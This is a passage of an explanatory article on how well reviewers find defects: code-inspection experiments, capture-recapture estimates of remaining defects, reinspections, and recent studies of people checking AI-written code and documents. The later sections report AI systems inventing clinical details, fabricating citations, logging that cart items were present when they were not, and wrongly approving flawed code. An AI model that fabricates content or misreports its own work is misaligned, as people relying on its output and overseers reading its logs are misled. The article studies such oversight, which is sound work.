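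Code readers' estimates of their own detection rates correlated most strongly with their real rates, at 0.79, compared with 0.57 for structural testers and no significant correlation for functional testers. Readers who gave higher estimates had usually found more, but nearly all of them could still have been too optimistic.

The testers overlooked many of the failures in their test output. The professionals' test inputs made about 62 percent of the defects visible in the program's output, but the professionals reported only 70 percent of those. Hetzel's participants noticed only about half of the failures that their tests produced. Companies rely on testers to count the defects that inspectors missed, so if their testers overlook failures as often, the count will omit some defects that tests revealed.

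### Which defects readers miss

Basili and Selby sorted their 34 defects, from four programs, into six types. Wagner converted the results for all 74 participants into the average share of each type that they missed:

| Type of defect | Number | Missed by code readers | Missed by functional testers | Missed by structural testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (e.g. a wrong arithmetic operator) | 8 | 29% | 36% | 41% |
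| Initialisation (e.g. a wrong starting value) | 2 | 35% | 25% | 54% |
| Interface (e.g. passing the wrong value to a procedure) | 13 | 53% | 69% | 75% |
| Control (e.g. a wrong condition in an IF statement) | 7 | 57% | 33% | 51% |
| Data (e.g. a wrong index for the last item in an array) | 3 | 79% | 72% | 73% |
| Cosmetic (e.g. a spelling mistake in a message) | 1 | 83% | 92% | 92% |

Code readers did significantly better than either group of testers on interface defects, perhaps because their method made them work out how the pieces of a program fitted together. Functional testers did best on control defects, which send the program down the wrong path. With the right input, a tester can see the result of such a defect without having to imagine the path, as a reader must.

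The rates for the rarer defect types are much less reliable. Wagner warns against generalising from a single study, and the 79 percent miss rate for data defects is based on only three defects. Two of these were in the bibliography database, where participants also found the smallest share of defects overall, so the high miss rate may have more to do with that program than with data defects in general. All three methods missed nearly the same share of data defects, and the differences were not statistically significant.

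The only cosmetic defect was an error message that read "word to long". Most people who read the code missed it, and so did over 90 percent of the testers. The defect wouldn't change a count of malfunctions, but it shows that people can overlook a mistake that needs no technical knowledge to recognise.

Basili and Selby also separated defects where code was wrong from defects where code was missing. Code readers found about 55 percent of each kind. Structural testers found only 39 percent of the omissions, and 44 percent of these testers found none in their program. The testers built their tests around the existing statements, while the code readers had a specification to compare the program with.

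This advantage may not carry over to the pull-request reviews that most programmers do today. Those reviewers usually read a change instead of the whole program, often with only a short description of what the change should do. Without a detailed specification, missing code is harder to spot. Everyone in these experiments also knew that there were defects, and their only task was to find them, so Basili and Selby's 60 percent is probably too high for everyday review.

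### Three pairs of inspectors at KAIST

Myers's reviewers used a loose procedure, and Basili and Selby's worked alone. In 1995, *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, by So, Lim and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), reported an experiment that came closer to Fagan's method. The inspectors had a briefing, a checklist, individual preparation and a meeting. But the researchers couldn't find enough volunteers for full teams, so each team had only two people, who shared all the roles. None of the inspectors had used Fagan's method before.

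The three pairs each inspected the same four Pascal programs, of 573 to 906 lines. The programs were independent solutions to one problem, deciding whether to launch an interceptor, and earlier researchers had found four defects in each:

| Team | Members | Defects found (of 16) | Detection rate | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A graduate student and an engineer with seven years' experience | 7 | 44% | 1 |
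| B | Two engineers with four years' experience each | 2 | 13% | 0 |
| C | Two graduate students, one with three years' industrial experience | 13 | 81% | 2 |
| All | | 22 of 48 | 46% | 3 |

Only team A's result was close to the average of 46 percent. An organisation that tried inspections once would conclude that they were useless if it had team B, but could report a success if it had team C. The teams' ability was the most important factor, according to So and colleagues, who found no significant relationship between the hours a team spent and the number of defects it found. Basili and Selby found none among their participants either. Extra time could still help, because the people who took longer in both studies may have done so because they were struggling.

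So and colleagues compared the inspections with two methods that an earlier experiment had applied to the same programs. In voting, a computer runs several versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their answers. In instrumentation, programmers add checks to the code that signal when something is wrong. The researchers conclude that none of the three methods detected more than half of the known errors. That is true of the average inspection team, but not of each method's pooled results. Together, the three inspection teams found 14 of the 17 defects known by then (82 percent), while voting and instrumentation each found 11 (65 percent).

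Team A found the seventeenth defect. One program calculated the slope of a line between two points, a and b, but its programmer had subtracted the x-coordinate of a third point, c, instead of b's. The program reached this line of code only when b and c had almost the same x-coordinate, so the answer was nearly always close enough. Over 1.1 million test cases had failed to expose the mistake, and three people had read the program without noticing it. One of them had added a check that would have caught it, but no test input had triggered it.

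So the list of known defects was incomplete, and a detection rate based on it was slightly too high. With the new defect included, the three teams found 23 of a possible 51, or 45 percent instead of 46. The correction is small, but nobody knows how many more defects the programs contained.

These programs were also unusual because they gave the right answer more than 99.99 percent of the time on average. Most of the easy defects had presumably been fixed before the inspection, so the 46 percent figure would be too low for new code. But a defect that tests rarely trigger isn't always hard to see. The slope mistake, for example, was one wrong letter in a short formula.

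### Why industrial rates are higher

Reviewers and professional code readers in these experiments found, on average, 38, 46 and about 60 percent of the defects. The industrial detection rates collected in 1997 had a median of about 65 percent, and Aetna reported 82 percent. The two main explanations for the difference are that the experiments may have made inspectors look worse than they are and that the industrial figures may leave out defects nobody discovered.

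Some conditions in the experiments made the work harder. The participants had never seen the programs before and couldn't ask the programmers what they had meant. Many were new to the method. Basili and Selby removed all the comments from the code, which they called a worst case for the readers. A company's inspectors often know the product, and after a few months they know the method too.

Other conditions made defects easier to find. Basili and Selby's professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on programs that averaged 227 lines, or about 80 lines an hour. Aetna's inspection meetings covered 539 statements of code an hour, although its inspectors had prepared beforehand. The experimental programs also had many defects. Myers's had about one for every four statements, so a reader who kept looking had a good chance of finding another.

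Companies use teams for inspections, but the low rates in these experiments can't all come from people working alone. Myers's teams of three had the lowest average, and Basili and Selby's code readers, who worked alone, had the highest. The programs were too different for this to show that teams are worse.

The other explanation is easier to check with arithmetic. Suppose inspectors really find a share p of the defects, and testers and users later discover a share q of the rest. The company will then report:

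measured rate = p / (p + q × (1 − p))

If q is 100 percent, the measured rate is correct. The lower it is, the better the inspection looks. The table shows how low q would have to be for the rates in the experiments to turn into typical industrial ones:

| True rate | Share of escaped defects discovered, if the company reports 65% | Share discovered, if the company reports 82% |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (Myers) | 33% | 13% |
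| 46% (KAIST) | 46% | 19% |
| 60% (Basili and Selby's code readers) | 81% | 33% |

The figures in the middle column are plausible, at least for companies that stop counting early. Basili and Selby's functional testers found about half of the defects in a program. If they had tested code that the code readers had already inspected, and had found half of the remaining defects, a company would have reported that the inspection caught 75 percent of the defects instead of the true 60. The measured rate would be even higher if the defects that readers miss are also hard for testers to find, as the data defects were.

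The right-hand column is harder to believe. If Aetna's inspectors had caught only 38 percent of the defects, as Myers's teams did, testing and six months of use would have had to miss 87 percent of the rest for the measured rate to reach 82 percent. That could happen with a program that people hardly used, but more likely Aetna's inspectors were better than Myers's teams or had an easier program. Undiscovered defects can therefore explain much of the gap between the experiments and a typical company, but probably not the gap between the experiments and the most successful companies. Selective publication is also a likely cause of that second gap, as are differences between teams, since Team C at KAIST matched Aetna's rate when measured against a known list of defects.

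The same formula distorts comparisons between companies, because worse testing makes inspections look better. Suppose inspectors at two companies both find 60 percent of the defects. A company whose testing eventually finds 90 percent of the remaining defects will report a rate of 63 percent, while one whose testing finds only 30 percent of them will report 83 percent.

A company could find out which explanation applies to its own figures by planting a few dozen defects in code before a normal inspection, then removing any that the inspectors missed. If the inspectors caught 80 percent of the planted defects, and the company's records a year later also showed 80 percent for the real ones, the experiments' artificial conditions would better explain their lower rates. If the inspectors caught only 50 percent of the planted defects, the records would probably be missing a lot of real ones, provided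 the planted defects were no harder to see than the programmers' own mistakes.

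## What a second reviewer or a second inspection adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40 percent of the defects in a program, and the second is just as likely to catch the defects the first one missed as the others. Together they would miss only 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). A third such reviewer would cut that to about 6 percent, and a fourth to less than 3.

A second reviewer or inspection usually adds less than it would if reviewers missed defects independently, because some defects are hard for everyone to see and reviewers tend to miss the same ones. These shared misses also make capture–recapture less reliable, since it estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers' lists.

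### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists developed capture–recapture to count animals. They catch some deer, mark and release them, and catch another group a few days later. If most of the second group have marks, the first catch must have included most of the herd.

The same reasoning works for two reviewers, A and B, who read a document separately. If A is equally likely to find any defect, A should have found about the same share of B's defects as of all the defects in the document:

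found by both / found by B = found by A / total

Solving for the total gives the estimate:

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If there are 100 defects and two independent reviewers each find 60, about 36 defects will be on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, the correct total. The reviewers have found 84 different defects, so 16 remain.

The reviewers don't need to be equally good. If A finds 80 of 100 defects and B finds 40, they share about 32, and the formula still gives 100. The document should stay the same between the two readings, which is easy to arrange. The formula also assumes that all defects are equally easy to find, and this is the assumption that usually fails, according to Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*.

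### Easy and hard defects

Suppose that 50 of the 100 defects are easy, with a 90 percent chance that any one reviewer finds them, and 50 are hard, with a 30 percent chance. Each reviewer still finds 60 defects on average:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Found by both | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Found by at least one | 49.5 | 25.5 | 75 |
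| Missed by both | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |

The second reviewer adds only 15 new defects to the first one's 60, so together they miss 25 percent of the defects instead of 16. Nearly all of the missed defects are hard ones.

The formula gives 60 × 60 / 45 = 80 defects in total. A manager would conclude that the reviewers had found 75 of the 80, a DRE of 94 percent, and that 5 remained. The true DRE is 75 percent, with 25 defects remaining.

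For two equally able reviewers, the general rule is:

share missed by both = (average share missed)² + variance

The variance measures how much the chance of detection differs between defects. Here every defect's chance is 0.3 above or below the average of 0.6, so the variance is 0.3², or 0.09, and together the reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 of the defects. A variance can't be negative, so if both reviewers find the same defects easy, unequal difficulty always makes the pair miss more than the simple calculation suggests. It also increases the overlap between their lists, which makes the estimated total number of defects too low.

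Adding more reviewers helps, but slowly:

| Reviewers | Missed if all defects are equally hard to find | Missed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 17% |
| 4 | 3% | 12% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% |

It takes four reviewers to do better than the 16 percent that seemed achievable with two. In a small real example, the best of three pairs of inspectors at KAIST found 13 of the 17 known defects. If the pairs had been independent, the other two together should have added about two more, but they added one. That difference is in the expected direction but far too small to prove anything.

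Reviewers with different strengths can do better than independent ones. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of finding one half of the defects and a 30 percent chance of finding the other half, while B's chances are the other way round. Each still finds 60:

| Pair of reviewers | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated DRE | True DRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defects equally hard | 36 | 84 | 100 | 84% | 84% |
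| Same defects hard for both | 45 | 75 | 80 | 94% | 75% |
| Different defects hard for each | 27 | 93 | 133 | 70% | 93% |

When two reviewers differ, the rule uses the covariance of their chances of finding each defect instead of the variance. The covariance is positive when they find the same defects easy and negative when they have opposite strengths. Wagner notes that Littlewood and colleagues use it to measure how similar two methods of finding defects are.

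Capture–recapture ranks the three pairs in the reverse of their true order. A company that chose its reviewers by their estimated DRE would pick people who overlook the same defects. It would find more defects by choosing a second reviewer with different knowledge, even though the smaller overlap between the two reviewers' lists would make the document look worse.

### First uses in software

Capture–recapture was first applied to software in 1972, when Mills proposed planting defects in a program before testing it and treating them like marked animals. If testers find 16 of 20 planted defects and 40 real ones, the estimated number of real defects is 40 × 20 / 16, or 50. But if planted defects are easier to find than real ones, as Musa and colleagues later argued, the estimate is too low. If the 40 real defects were only half of the total, for example, the true number would be 80. In 1973,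 Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester, whose list could be compared with the first tester's.

Eick and colleagues at AT&T applied the method to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Inspectors searched design documents separately before each meeting, and the researchers compared the inspectors' lists. Their model allowed some inspectors to be better than others but assumed that every defect was equally easy to find. The teams found about 15 to 200 defects in each of 13 inspections, mostly 20 to 50.

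Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so Eick and colleagues asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors agreed that documents with low estimates had few defects. This is weak support for the estimates, because inspectors who have all missed the same hard defects will also tend to think that few remain. Basili and Selby's professionals, for example, greatly overestimated the share of defects they had found.

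Inspectors' guesses aren't always that poor. Briand and colleagues cite a study by El Emam and others in which inspectors' estimates of their own effectiveness had a median error of zero. Their guesses were about as likely to be too high as too low, but any single guess could have been far off.

### Correcting for difficulty

One remedy is to sort the defects by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. In the example, the formula gives 45 × 45 / 40.5 = 50 for the easy defects and 15 × 15 / 4.5 = 50 for the hard ones, so the total of 100 is exactly right. Vander Wiel and Votta found in simulations that grouping improved the estimates. But someone has to decide which defects are hard, and the hardest ones may not be on any list.

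Wohlin and colleagues tried to solve this in 1995 by sorting defects according to how many reviewers had found them. Their reviewers read a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes. Without sorting, the estimates were too low. Separating the mistakes that more than 40 percent of reviewers had found from the rest brought the estimates closer, but they were still too low. Putting the mistakes that only one reviewer had found in a separate group made the estimates too high.

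Another remedy is to use a formula that allows for unequal difficulty from the start. Two such formulas, both from biology, rely on the defects that only one reviewer found, because a long list of these suggests that many others escaped everyone. If k reviewers have found D different defects, the simplest version of the "jackknife" estimate is:

total = D + (k − 1)/k × (defects found by exactly one reviewer)

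An alternative by the statistician Anne Chao also uses the number found by exactly two reviewers:

total = D + (found by exactly one)² / (2 × found by exactly two)

These are the average results for the 100 easy and hard defects:

| | Two reviewers | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Different defects found | 75 | 88 |
| Estimate assuming equal difficulty | 80 | 89 |
| Chao's estimate | 85 | 102 |
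| Jackknife estimate | 90 | 104 |
| True total | 100 | 100 |

With four reviewers, the two formulas that allow for some defects being harder to find than others give estimates close to the true total. The formula that assumes all defects are equally hard to find gives an estimate of only one remaining defect, when there are twelve. With two reviewers, all three estimates are too low.

### Tests on requirements documents

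Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on real requirements documents. The data came from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which 25 software professionals read the documents without any special technique. Two of the documents described a cash machine and a parking garage, and had 29 and 27 defects their writers had made by accident. The other two specified ground software for satellites and had 15 to 18 defects, which NASA had discovered later in development.

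Six to eight people read each document. To see how the number of inspectors affected the estimates, the researchers formed every possible smaller hypothetical team from these readers. Six readers, for example, can form 20 teams of three. These teams share members, so they provide much less evidence than 20 real inspections would.

The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, they could be substantially too low, and no estimator was accurate enough to be useful. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), an earlier analysis of data from the same experiments, also found the largest underestimates with fewer than four inspectors. Both papers recommend the jackknife estimator for teams of at least four. The errors may have been larger than they appeared, because the total treated as correct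 for the satellite documents left out any defects that NASA never discovered.

The estimate is even less reliable when a document has few defects. Suppose a document has 15 defects and two reviewers find 6 each. If they share 3, the simple formula gives a total of 12. If they share 2, it gives 18, and if they share only 1, it gives 36. If they share none, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Biologists usually work with at least 50 animals and, as a rule of thumb, set traps on five occasions, or preferably seven to ten. Each occasion corresponds to one reviewer, and few companies would pay for that many.

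Briand and colleagues also tried to correct the estimates using the average error from earlier inspections, with limited success. The easy-and-hard example shows one way this can fail. In that example, the estimate of 80 needs to be multiplied by 1.25. If the next document has 100 defects that are all equally hard to find, the formula will correctly give 100, and the correction will raise it to 125.

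Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues, in *Defect content estimation for two reviewers*, say reliable estimates are difficult or even impossible to get with just two reviewers, which is the common case. A manager can still use the two reviewers' lists to estimate a minimum. If the simple formula gives a total of 80, there are probably at least 80 defects, provided the reviewers have similar strengths and the lists are long enough that chance matters little.

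### Inspecting the same document twice

A company that suspects many defects remain can hold a second inspection, or reinspection. *Investigating the cost-effectiveness of reinspections in software development* (Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger, 2001) describes an experiment in Vienna in which 31 student teams inspected a requirements document, then inspected it again after the defects found the first time had been removed. Wagner reports that the teams found 46 percent of all defects in the first inspection and 21 percent in the second.

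Wagner's wording leaves open whether the 21 percent is a share of all the defects or only of those that remained. An earlier paper helps to settle this. Biffl, Halling and Kohle (2000), in *Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle*, also describe 31 teams reinspecting a requirements document, apparently in the same experiment. Wagner gives their rates as 45.2 percent for the first inspection and 36.5 percent for the second. The combined rate for the two inspections depends on how one reads the second figure:

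| Second figure is a share of | Combined rate, 2001 paper | Combined rate, 2000 paper |
|---|---|---|
| All defects | 67% | 82% |
| Remaining defects | 57% | 65% |

The papers' results agree only if the 21 percent is a share of all defects and the 36.5 percent is a share of those remaining after the first inspection. In that case, the second inspection in the 2000 paper found 36.5 percent of the remaining 54.8 percent, or 20 percent of all defects, which is close to the other paper's 21 percent. Together, the two inspections therefore very probably caught 65 to 67 percent of the defects.

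If the second inspection had been as effective as the first, it would have caught 46 percent of the remaining defects, for a combined rate of 71 percent. It actually caught about 39 percent of them. This drop is much smaller than in the easy-and-hard example, where the second reviewer catches 60 percent of all defects but only 37.5 percent of those the first reviewer missed. But the students already knew the document, which may have partly made up for the remaining defects being harder to find. A new team would not have had that advantage, though it might have missed different defects.

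The second inspection took more time per defect found, 1.9 person-hours compared with 1.2 in the first, according to Wagner. For defects in the two higher severity classes, the time rose from 2.9 to 4.2 person-hours. Biffl and colleagues still calculated, under assumptions they considered conservative, that the second inspection saved more time than it took for most teams. This is plausible because, in Wagner's survey, removing a defect during system testing took about 8 hours on average, while fixing one found in a requirements review took only about 1 hour. The savings are smaller if many of the remaining defects would never have caused a failure.

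### Deciding whether to inspect again

Without an estimate of the remaining defects, a company can decide whether to reinspect a document by comparing the number of defects found with its usual average. But Briand and colleagues note that the company may then reinspect a good document, or pass a bad one because the inspectors did poorly. If the company sets a minimum number of defects per page, inspectors may also be tempted to stop once they reach it.

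Capture–recapture doesn't need past data, but it usually underestimates how many defects remain, which is the more dangerous error. If the company reinspects whenever the estimate exceeds 10 remaining defects, the document with easy and hard defects will pass, because the estimate is 5 when 25 actually remain.

Estimates of the total number of defects improve with data from a second inspection. Biffl and Grossmann (2001), in *Evaluating the accuracy of defect estimation models based on inspection data*, tested several ways of combining the defect lists from 31 teams' first and second inspections. With the best method, every estimator's average was within 20 percent of the true total, and every individual estimate was within 40 percent.

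A 20 percent error in the estimated total causes a much larger percentage error in the number of defects left. If a document had 100 defects and two inspections found 67, 33 remain. An estimated total of 80 would suggest that 13 remain, and an estimate of 120 would suggest 53. The company has already paid for the second inspection by then, so the better estimate can only help it decide whether to run a third.

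A second inspection doesn't always make capture-recapture estimates more accurate. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, studied requirements documents that students had written for real projects and then used to build software. The estimates of the number of defects were too low after one inspection and too high after two. One possible reason is that people who read a document again look for new problems instead of reporting the old ones, which reduces the overlap between inspections and raises the estimate. Walia and Carver still found the estimates useful for deciding whether to reinspect, since that decision needs only a rough idea of how many defects remain.

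### More reviewers at Bell Laboratories

In a compiler project at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, Porter and colleagues randomly varied how many people inspected each piece of code and whether they worked as one team or two. Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs, or two reviewers into two separate readers, didn't help either.

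In the inspections with two or four reviewers, the median share of defects found by more than one person during preparation was zero, and separate teams found almost entirely different defects, so overlap can't explain this result.

If four reviewers each find different defects, they should find about twice as many as two reviewers. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams lost some of this advantage in their meetings, where they dismissed more of the reported issues, possibly including real defects. The larger teams also found no more new defects in meetings than the smaller teams did.

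Chance may have played a part too. The inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, and a typical piece of code had about 300 lines, so a team usually found only three or four. With so few defects, reviewers can find entirely different ones without having different strengths. If two people each find 2 of 10 equally visible defects at random, their lists will have nothing in common 62 percent of the time. Only 13 inspections used a single team of four, compared with 26 that used a single team of two, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement from the larger team.

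In some inspections, much as in the Vienna experiment, the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before a second team read the code. For teams of two, this raised the median time until the last meeting from 10 working days to 20, and the researchers stopped the practice after four inspections. They found no clear gain in the number of defects detected.

They tentatively suggest that a second team helps only when there are more defects than one team can find. That fits the Vienna document, which still had more than half of its defects after the first inspection. Nobody knew how many defects were left in the compiler, so the extra reviewers may have found little because the code was already good, or because the remaining defects were too hard for them to find.

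## People checking code and documents written by AI

The reviewers discussed so far were checking work written by other people. When an AI agent writes the code, the person checking it is often the one who asked for it, and usually works alone. Few researchers have planted errors in AI-written work and counted how many the reviewers caught. In a 2026 experiment, programmers fixed 39 percent of the defects that had slipped past a coding agent's automatic checks.

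### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six functions. Two of the six were correct. Two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed it out. The other two had a silent defect, which the checks missed because it broke a less obvious requirement or appeared only with unusual inputs. Participants had the full written requirements and a warning in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read, run and edit the code or question the agent about it.

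Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The researchers counted only repairs, so anyone who noticed a defect but couldn't fix it counts as having missed it. The rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. With only six tasks, a slightly different selection could have changed the average a lot.

Programming skill also made a difference:

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
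|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The advanced programmers did about as well as Basili and Selby's professional code readers, who found roughly 60 percent of the defects in code written by people. The comparison is rough because finding defects was the code readers' only task.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded, and only one said the opposite.

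Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped those who missed it. In the successful attempts, participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62 percent, compared with 43 percent), which fits with more reading and thinking.

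After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may explain part of the increase. Fagan's inspectors also got this kind of feedback, through checklists of errors from earlier inspections.

People seemed to be more careful after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. These add up to 13 fixes, but the paper's overall rate of 40 percent for silent defects that followed an obvious failure requires 14. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, a difference this large would arise by chance about 14 percent of the time, so the effect may not be real.

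People can do worse when nobody has told them what the code must withstand. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant whose code had security flaws that the task didn't mention. Developers caught flaws in only two sessions. In one, the developer saw at once that a malicious user could edit anybody's profile. In the other, the developer asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it named some. The AI introduced the flaws itself, which makes the test more realistic than one with planted defects, but there was no fixed list of flaws from which to calculate a detection rate.

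### Errors in drafted documents

There is less evidence on documents. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. The researchers audited 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. This is a detection rate of 83 percent (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 97 percent), based on six readings of a single error.

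The omissions are harder to interpret. When the physicians wrote notes on the same six cases by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers took this as a sign the items weren't critical to safety. It could also mean physicians wouldn't notice if a draft left them out.

A model rule of the New York courts requires careful review of AI-assisted filings, but Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found no body of evidence on how likely reviewers are to catch an error. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a draft points to a precedent that the AI overlooked. According to Williams, the only way to find one is to redo the research.

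*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. If anyone checked those citations before filing, they missed the fabrications. Nobody knows how many other fabrications lawyers removed before filing, so these cases don't give a detection rate either.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company supervised an AI agent that used a web browser. Its tasks were to put a pizza in a shopping cart, compile a list of recipes and work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. The participants could watch the agent, read a log of its steps and correct it, yet 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion ended with a wrong result. One participant, who also ordered garlic puffs and fries, believed a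 log entry that all three items were in the cart when there were only two. The 16 failures don't give a detection rate, because the researchers counted final results and not the errors that participants corrected along the way.

They later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but their final answers were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than without the display. With only twelve participants, a moderate gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

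With long documents, it's often unclear what counts as an error. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, searched notes from three such products and collected 13,678 candidate errors. Of these, 5,898 passed a filter for importance, and 618 remained after two AI models were told to refute any they defensibly could. Between 28 and 97 percent of the notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard, and a physician's detection rate would depend on the standard too.

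### Starting from an AI's review

AI can also do some of the checking, either alone or by giving a human reviewer a list of problems to start from. OpenAI researchers tested both arrangements in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into short pieces of code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece.

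ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticise answers, both caught substantially more bugs than the contractors did. The contractors made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. If anything, the choice of bugs should have favoured people, because the contractors who inserted them had tried to pick ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts.

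The AI critics also produced more nitpicks and reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms.

CriticGPT reviewed answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, people who saw its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24 percent of the time. Without a critique, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time. But the two figures cover different sets of answers, since the 24 percent includes only those CriticGPT had flagged.

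In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals, reviewed small programs with 48 planted issues. AI hadn't written the programs, but the experiment is a good test of what people add to an AI's list:

| What the developer started from | Planted issues already listed | Planted issues in the final review (median) |
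|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 50% |
| A review by GPT-4 | 42% on average | 50% |
| A complete list, presented as an AI's review | 100% | 100% |

Developers who started from an AI's review found the same median share of issues as developers did without AI. If they had found half of the issues that GPT-4 missed, the combined rate would have been about 71 percent (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). They mostly commented on the places the AI had already mentioned. They reported more issues in total, 11.8 on average instead of 7.7, but the extra ones tended to be minor, and the reviews took just as long.

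Developers can probably find issues that an AI reviewer misses. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), Tufano and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 spotted only 10 percent of the quality issues that people had raised in 240 pull requests, though about 40 percent of its additional comments pointed to real problems. They suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after the reviewers have submitted their own. Similarly, inspectors who prepare separately before a meeting avoid influencing each other.

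Wrong suggestions can do more harm than incomplete ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Rating an image is different from searching a text for errors, so the effect on document review could be smaller.

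GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 42 percent figure is weak evidence of how current AI reviewers perform. The developers' habit of sticking to the supplied list may have changed less. Kamalı and colleagues write that future research still needs to compare human, AI and combined review.

### AI reviewers without people

Newer AI reviewers catch most planted defects in code, though some also reject a lot of correct code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) compares eight models on defects planted in the kind of scientific code that AI writes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on benchmark programs with planted bugs.

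In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems to review. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a similar test of one AI checker with 90 mistakes in papers about AI. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could find the citation errors they had planted in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs.

| Test | Planted errors caught | False alarms |
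|---|---|---|
| *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* | 66–98% (31 to 46 of 47) | 0–58% of correct changes |
| *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* | About 99% | 14–16% of correct programs |
| Litvak | 30–71% | Not measured |
| *To Err Is Human* | 60% | 17% of reported mistakes |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 | 84% | About 59% of reported errors |

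(The last figure is calculated from GPT-5's detection rate and its F1 score of 55 percent, which combines the detection rate with the share of reports that are correct.)

The detection rates mean little without the false alarm rates, because a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every defect. In the astrophysics test, gpt-5.6-sol caught 46 of the 47 defects but also rejected 40 of the 69 correct changes.

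A false alarm rate of 16 percent can make most of an AI reviewer's rejections wrong if few programs have bugs. Suppose the reviewer catches 99 percent of buggy programs and wrongly rejects 16 percent of the rest. If 10 out of 100 programs have bugs, it will reject about 10 correctly and 14 wrongly. If 30 have bugs, it will reject about 30 correctly and 11 wrongly. In both cases, someone has to check the rejected programs to separate the real bugs from the false alarms.

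An AI can also reject bad code for the wrong reason. gpt-5.6-sol rejected 46 defective changes and named the planted defect in 44 of them. In a small test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude was given five reviews of a function that used the wrong interpolation method. Each time, it questioned an assumption about sorting instead and then declared the function correct. Detection rates for the planted bugs ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending largely on whether the code itself gave any sign of what it was supposed to do.

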